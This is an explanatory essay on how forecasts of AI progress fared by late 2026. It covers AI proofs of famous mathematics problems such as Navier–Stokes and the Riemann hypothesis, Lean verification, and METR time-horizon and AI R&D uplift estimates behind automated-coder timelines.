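Most of the forecasts are about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture about three-dimensional spheres.

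### The forecasts and their wording

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. The respondents were AI researchers, many of whom probably knew little about research mathematics. The question gave Millennium problems only as an example, so another problem of similar standing should count too.

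The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, an easier question, whether AI will solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" someone else in solving one (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures crosses 50% in about 2037. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

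Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest wording. The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal has to publish the result. (A problem is undecidable if it can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.) The median forecast was December 2035 when only 17 people had made one, and August 2035 when 18 had.

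Anything that meets the Metaculus test also meets the other two, so the Metaculus test can't be met before them. Yet Metaculus users gave the earliest date, and AI Impacts' respondents gave the latest. The dates evidently depended more on who answered than on what the question required.

Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, probably in answer to LEAP's question. He now calls this forecast "woefully off". He credits only a few people with getting it right, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 prediction as fantasy.

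### FrontierMath

Forecasters could also watch FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level problems with known answers. Murphy and colleagues compare these problems to ones that might take a doctoral student several days.

In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. The median LEAP expert had expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%.

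Todd's two forecasts imply that the odds of a correct answer would roughly triple each year from 2026 to 2030, but the odds rose more than 20-fold in the first nine months of 2026. He had allowed for fast progress late in the decade, but most of it came in a single year.

### The results of 2026

At the end of 2025, it was still reasonable to think that AI couldn't do much with open problems. On 20 November 2025, OpenAI released a paper on ten problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that its model GPT-5 had supposedly solved. According to Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben*, the model had found overlooked solutions online. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its system had proved another Erdős problem in six hours. The proof was new but covered only the easier of two versions of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website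 on the Erdős problems, compared its difficulty to that of a contest problem.

Mathematicians had somewhat better results with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. They tried it on 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23, equaled the best known solution to 36 and fell short on the rest.

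On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that such models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research. The seven best-known results came between July and December.

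- **19 July, Jacobian conjecture.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had disproved this conjecture from 1939, which held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever it changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.
- **8 September, Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.
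- **6 October, Unique Games Conjecture.** OpenAI proved this conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest puzzles whose answers are quick to check, as Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).
- **20 November, Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of this 1859 conjecture about the pattern behind the prime numbers.
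- **23 November, VP ≠ VNP.** Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no short recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant without the minus signs, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
- **24 November, polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** OpenAI disproved the claim that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, according to Sophie Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).
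- **2 December, invariant subspace problem.** Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the two trivial ones, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

The Unique Games proof was one of 706 results that OpenAI published that October day. Understanding AI notes that mathematicians now call the release "The Drop".

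### How the Navier–Stokes proof works

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the pushes on it. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite.

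For the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a fluid's motion stays smooth forever when there is no outside force. Statements C and D are that it can break down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of C and D.

Someone trying to prove C gets to choose the force f, so they can pick a flow that breaks down, put it into the equation, and solve for f. There is always an answer, but usually the force becomes infinite at the same moment as the flow, which means the force itself caused the breakdown. For the proof to work, the other terms in the equation have to grow without limit and cancel each other so precisely that the force stays smooth.

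Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built flows from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force. Together the layers produce a singularity, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough for the prize. The AI's main contribution was to get past this last obstacle.

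OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, shrinking as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite because kinetic energy depends on volume as well as speed. If the speed rises tenfold while the volume of the fast region shrinks a thousandfold, the energy in that region falls to a tenth.

On 1 September, OpenAI began using groups of AI agents, running an unreleased model, to work on all the open Millennium problems. It had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion stays smooth and others that it can break down. As a warm-up, the company also gave agents the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the motion of such a fluid can break down without any outside force.

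The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

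People chose the problem, divided up the work and decided when to change course, but the agents wrote the proof. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were using several companies' models to develop the same Spanish approach. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI benefited from the work they did with its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use helped to improve its models.

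### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians relied on Lean to check the proofs, because they could not have refereed so many long ones so quickly by reading them. AlphaProof had already used Lean for Olympiad problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both teams' work on fluids.

Ordinary programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text", and don't allow operations that don't fit the type, such as taking the square root of text. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as data of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B.

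Suppose Lean's library contains a function h that turns any proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that it is even. If k is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, then h(k) is a proof that 12 is even. If k were instead a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, Lean would reject h(k) because k would have the wrong type. A small program called the kernel checks types this way at every step of a proof, back to a few basic axioms.

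The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. An AI may have produced the commands that generate the steps by trial and error, and those commands may contain bugs. This is how mathematicians could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, although it runs to 17 million lines.

The kernel would accept a valid proof of a slightly wrong statement, so somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This was easier than usual for the Riemann hypothesis because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before anyone had a proof to fit to it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement, and separate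 checkers then went through the proof itself. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran the check on his own computer.

### What Claude did on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is zero at every negative even integer and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be.

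In August 2026 Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude found after staff asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The company did not expect those methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros stay a fixed distance away from real part 1 but need not lie on the line at ½. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

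In an account that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he supplied the starting point for the proof and Claude did most of the work to finish it. He says he had noticed two ideas that worked well together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him.

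He gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting how many times a polynomial has the same root, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates this repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an operation from a different part of number theory. Claude worked out that the chain needed about √X steps for a sum of length X. Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks.

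The announcement surprised even people who had seen the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, though thezvi points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement.

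### Which wordings the results satisfy

| Wording | Jacobian conjecture | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | arguably | yes | yes, if human guidance is allowed |
| LEAP: solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist | no, not a Millennium problem | yes | yes |
| Metaculus: work independently and publish in a peer-reviewed journal | no, not a Millennium problem | not yet | probably never, since Alpöge guided the work |

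AI Impacts' median was therefore about 28 years too late, and LEAP's was about 11 years too late. The Metaculus question remains unresolved pending journal publication. Someone will also have to decide whether 10,000 agents were "operating independently" while OpenAI's researchers were redirecting them and passing ideas between groups.

Awarding the prize takes even longer, because a solution must first appear in print, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money for Navier–Stokes. The Clay Institute hasn't decided what to do about the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, because it wrote the rules before AI was a consideration.

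A forecaster who expected an AI proof in 2026 could still have lost a bet that required acceptance by a journal or the Clay Institute. The bet's wording can move the date by several years, but a median forecast of 2054 would still be much too late.

### Why the gap was smaller than expected

LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers, by 2030. On the straight-line estimate, the same forecasts put the solution of a Millennium problem, a famous open one, in about 2037, seven years later. The FrontierMath score actually passed 75% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, so the gap was nine months at most. Roughly four of the panel's 11 years of error came from underestimating progress on problems with known answers, and the other seven came from expecting a gap between the two achievements.

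There were good reasons to expect open problems to be harder for AI than benchmark problems. An open problem may need methods that nobody has invented, whereas somebody must already be able to solve a benchmark problem in order to write it. In March 2026 Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they're fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. Todd likewise thought that solving problems like FrontierMath's might be quite different from having new insights. Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians, including Tao, who mentioned two other obstacles, acquiring expertise in narrow areas and learning from the trial and error of a long project.

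Daniel Litt had also pointed out that research takes much longer than a contest. In July 2025 he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and, according to Willison, answered "Obviously not".

The gap turned out small partly because a new result may need fewer new ideas than outsiders expect. The Navier–Stokes proof completed a strategy that two people had been developing for years. The Riemann proof combined an old argument with tools from elsewhere in number theory, the second of Tao's two possibilities. A model trained on most published mathematics is well placed to find such connections, because hardly any human knows more than a few areas in depth. Mathematicians may still discover something entirely new in those 17 million lines, but the evidence so far favours new connections between known ideas.

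Companies also dealt with the long timescale of research by running many agents at once. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours work at most 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, so they could build on each other's partial results. An hour of an agent's time isn't the same as an hour of a mathematician's, but the project was clearly much bigger than a contest problem.

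Lean probably helped too, because it can check a proof without the answer key that a benchmark needs. A company can therefore train a model on unsolved statements as well as solved ones. It's hard to say how much this mattered for Navier–Stokes. In OpenAI's account, the agents found the proof before it was translated into Lean, so Lean confirmed the result but may not have guided the search.

The gap may also look smaller than it is because companies announce their successes. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September and solved one, although it moved agents off the others before they had much time to work on them. Four remain unsolved, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis largely answers the worry about selection, because people had named it in advance as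 the problem to watch, so nobody can say that AI happened to pick an easy one. That seems right, and it makes the proof better evidence than any of the other six results, but it is only one problem.

### Proofs and understanding

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many areas, but they object that companies have made solving problems the goal when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

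Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for mathematical insight, because no human could do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians would then study the proof, simplify it and connect it to other work until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that releases hundreds of proofs in a day leaves this work to others, who may not be willing to do it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long with little of the usual explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin compares this to landing on the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it.

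Tao, quoted by Willison, also worries that AI companies are using up the limited supply of good open problems. If a rumour can set thousands of AI agents to work on a problem, mathematicians may stop sharing their ideas. Students also learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed but learned a lot, including that if you keep taking differences between successive nth powers, you eventually get n! every time.

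The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and mathematicians accept it anyway. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

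AI can also help mathematicians interpret proofs. Noahpinion notes that Tao used AI to understand the solution to the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge thinks others will greatly simplify his proof, perhaps very soon. The medallists are right that a proof no longer guarantees an insight, but they haven't shown that the insights won't follow. It's too early to judge, since the Riemann proof is about two weeks old and, as James Maynard of Oxford says, no human fully understands it yet.

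The dispute affects what "superhuman mathematician" should mean. If the test is proving or disproving famous conjectures, the best AI systems now outperform the best specialists, who had failed on these problems for decades. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in October that AI was "already in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics. But the companies chose most of the problems, and a first-rate number theorist chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

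A fairer test would fix a list of open problems in advance and count both failures and successes. Epoch AI has started something like this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. If AI solved far more of them than specialists did in the same period, without human guidance, there would be little doubt that it was superhuman at solving problems.

Mathematicians also decide what to work on and invent the ideas that later work depends on. Riemann is famous for a conjecture he couldn't prove, and to match him, an AI would have to pose conjectures that other people find worth decades of effort. It might take decades to find out whether it had. An AI's ability to explain mathematics would be much quicker to test. Researchers could give one group of graduate students an AI's account of a new proof and another group an expert's account, then see which group uses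 the proof to solve more new problems.

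## Software engineering and AI research: forecasts that moved later, then earlier

Nearly everyone who forecast AI's progress in mathematics gave dates that were too late, but forecasts for software engineering have moved first later and then earlier. In April 2025 a small research group published a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading AI company in 2027. By December its members had moved their dates later. During 2026 they moved them earlier, and in November they predicted that AI good enough to replace AI companies' researchers as well as their programmers would probably arrive in 2027.

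Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, the AI Futures Project. Its forecasts use two main milestones. The automated coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The superhuman AI researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. An AI could reach either milestone without beating the best person at every task. If a company can run thousands of copies of an AI cheaply, it may prefer them to its engineers even if the best engineers still design better software.

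AI beat every student team at the 2025 programming finals, but contest problems take a few hours at most and come with a judge that can test the answers. Engineers at an AI company spend weeks changing code that other people wrote, and often have to work out what their colleagues want. Forecasters therefore needed a measure that covers longer work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of them used METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The easiest set has 66 small steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR enlarged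 the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026).

Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve assumes that

odds of success = (h / t)^k,

where t is the time a task takes a person, and h and k are numbers that METR fits for each model. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the model's time horizon at 50% success. The exponent k measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

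Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, measured by how long the tasks take people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, these figures imply a cut of about a third. The model would then succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. If the same pattern held for very short tasks, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. The model itself may need a few minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

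According to Understanding AI, the 50% horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Megan Kinniment, who worked on the study, told IEEE Spectrum that she hadn't expected such a clear exponential. The horizon has grown faster lately, doubling about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and then twice in the next six months.

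The newest figures are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Its range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, a span of almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

### From a horizon to a date

To forecast when the automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project had to estimate the time horizon a model needs before a company can do without human programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate in December 2025 was a horizon of three years at 80% success. There is no agreed figure, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

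The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that horizon has to double about nine times to reach one year and about 10.5 times to reach three years.

| How the horizon grows | Months to reach 1 year | Months to reach 3 years |
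|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 63 | 74 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 36 | 42 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 25 | 27 |

These answers run from spring 2028 to the middle of 2032, and all of them start from the same measurement.

In the last row, growth is superexponential and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Growth might speed up this way if each further doubling takes fewer new skills, just as an engineer who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project without learning twice as much. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four, including METR's horizon, apparently because of models trained to reason. If a new training method made the line steeper once, the forecast should use a straight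 line with the new slope, but if the line keeps getting steeper, the date comes much sooner. A year or two of data is consistent with either pattern, so past data don't settle the matter.

A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. METR has found a related problem with benchmarks. Its *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

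Naam thinks the gap between METR's tasks and real work is much larger than Redwood does. He calculates from OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam mentions that someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, which would still delay the automated coder by about two doublings of task length, or eight months at the recent pace.

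### AI 2027 and the later dates that followed

In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the authors says that events in the April 2025 scenario AI 2027 happen sooner than the authors' median dates but close to the dates most of them thought most likely, which were around 2027 or 2028. Readers, however, often treat the scenario as a prediction that its authors thought more likely than not.

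A forecast's most likely year and its median can easily differ by several years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

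Another participant in that discussion pointed out that writing a scenario by choosing the most likely next event at each step gives a date earlier than even the most likely one. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking eight, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome gets a total of 20 months. But the chance that all ten steps go quickly is under 3%. The most likely number of slow steps is three, which makes the most likely total 38 months.

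Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median forecast of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder test than the automated coder. The group's model at the time gave December 2028. Lifland chose a later date because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which gave dates three to five years later than the old one. The main reason was that it assumed less help from AI in the period before AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's own date had therefore moved by about two years, much less than the model's. (The new milestone was also a bit easier, so his forecast for the same event moved slightly more than that.)

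Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both dates earlier again, Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its method and tested new models. He had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the simple calculation that starts from 4 hours, the faster doubling moves the date about 16 months earlier and the lower requirement about 6, so most of the revision came from measurements.

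The group also compared real events with AI 2027 and judged that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply on Second Thoughts noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's, which at least suggests that customers find the models useful.

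Others using similar methods got later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model. According to METR's summary, it predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032.

### The August calculation

By August 2026 the group preferred to forecast directly from uplift. The advantage is that people have a rough idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide, but can only guess at the horizon it needs.

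The simple version of the method has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the time until the automated coder is

d × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

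| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Target uplift 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends most on the doubling time, because the time to reach the target is proportional to it. The choice of target has little effect, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling.

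Kokotajlo's own median was November 2027, earlier than the simple answer. In the full model, better coding speeds up AI research, which produces better coders. Lifland's median was January 2030, and Brendan Halstead's, in his first forecast, was January 2029. The forecasters were very uncertain about these dates. Lifland, for example, put a 10% chance on the automated coder arriving after October 2070.

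Lifland and colleagues also ran the model once with the time horizon and once with company revenue in place of uplift. They were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak support for those dates, though, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and all three rely on the same projection of computing power and research progress.

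### Do programmers know how much AI helps them?

The doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months because two researchers he trusts thought growth was slower.

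In early 2025, METR had experienced developers do some randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The group answers that a constant bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true gain, a reported rise from 0.25 to 3 means a true rise from about 0.08 to 1, which is still 12-fold. This is correct, but it requires the bias to be constant, and staff at a company whose models are suddenly famous may well exaggerate more than they did a year earlier.

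A broader survey points to slower growth. METR (2026) asked people who use AI in technical work how much more valuable it makes their output. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain above 1 doubles about every 7 months. The last two imply a doubling time of 20 months, which would move the simple forecast from 2028 to late 2033. Value differs from coding speed, and the same respondents gave a median of 3 times for speed. Still, they evidently didn't expect uplift to rise sharply soon.

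Randomised trials would avoid relying on self-reports, but they have become hard to run. METR's later trial found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) thinks the true figure was higher, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took.

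Counting code doesn't solve the problem either. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that it still implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and thought. Even infinitely fast coding would then free only half their time, so they could at most double their experiments and their code. An eightfold rise means that researchers have found uses for code beyond the fixed amount each experiment needs. However, the extra code might be worth little if it mostly tests ideas that turn out to be bad. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

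Outside AI companies, most of the extra code hasn't become extra software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If the present uplift is set to 1.3, to match the increase in releases, the August formula gives February 2029, nine months later than Kokotajlo's version. This is a serious objection to any forecast based on lines of code, but less so to a forecast about AI research, because AI companies use much of their code for experiments that they never release.

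### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring how quickly a company's models improve. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

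METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, partly because one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

The estimate varies widely with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks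 than its rivals' are.

The LessWrong user dprkay replotted the index in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute, so its 80% is the weakest part of the estimate.

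Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

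It is unclear which way the secrecy would bias the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research was accelerating. But the company's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of that report. METR also took no payment and had the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material. The headline figure of 2 therefore deserves to be taken seriously, along with METR's wide range around it.

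### The forecast of November 2026

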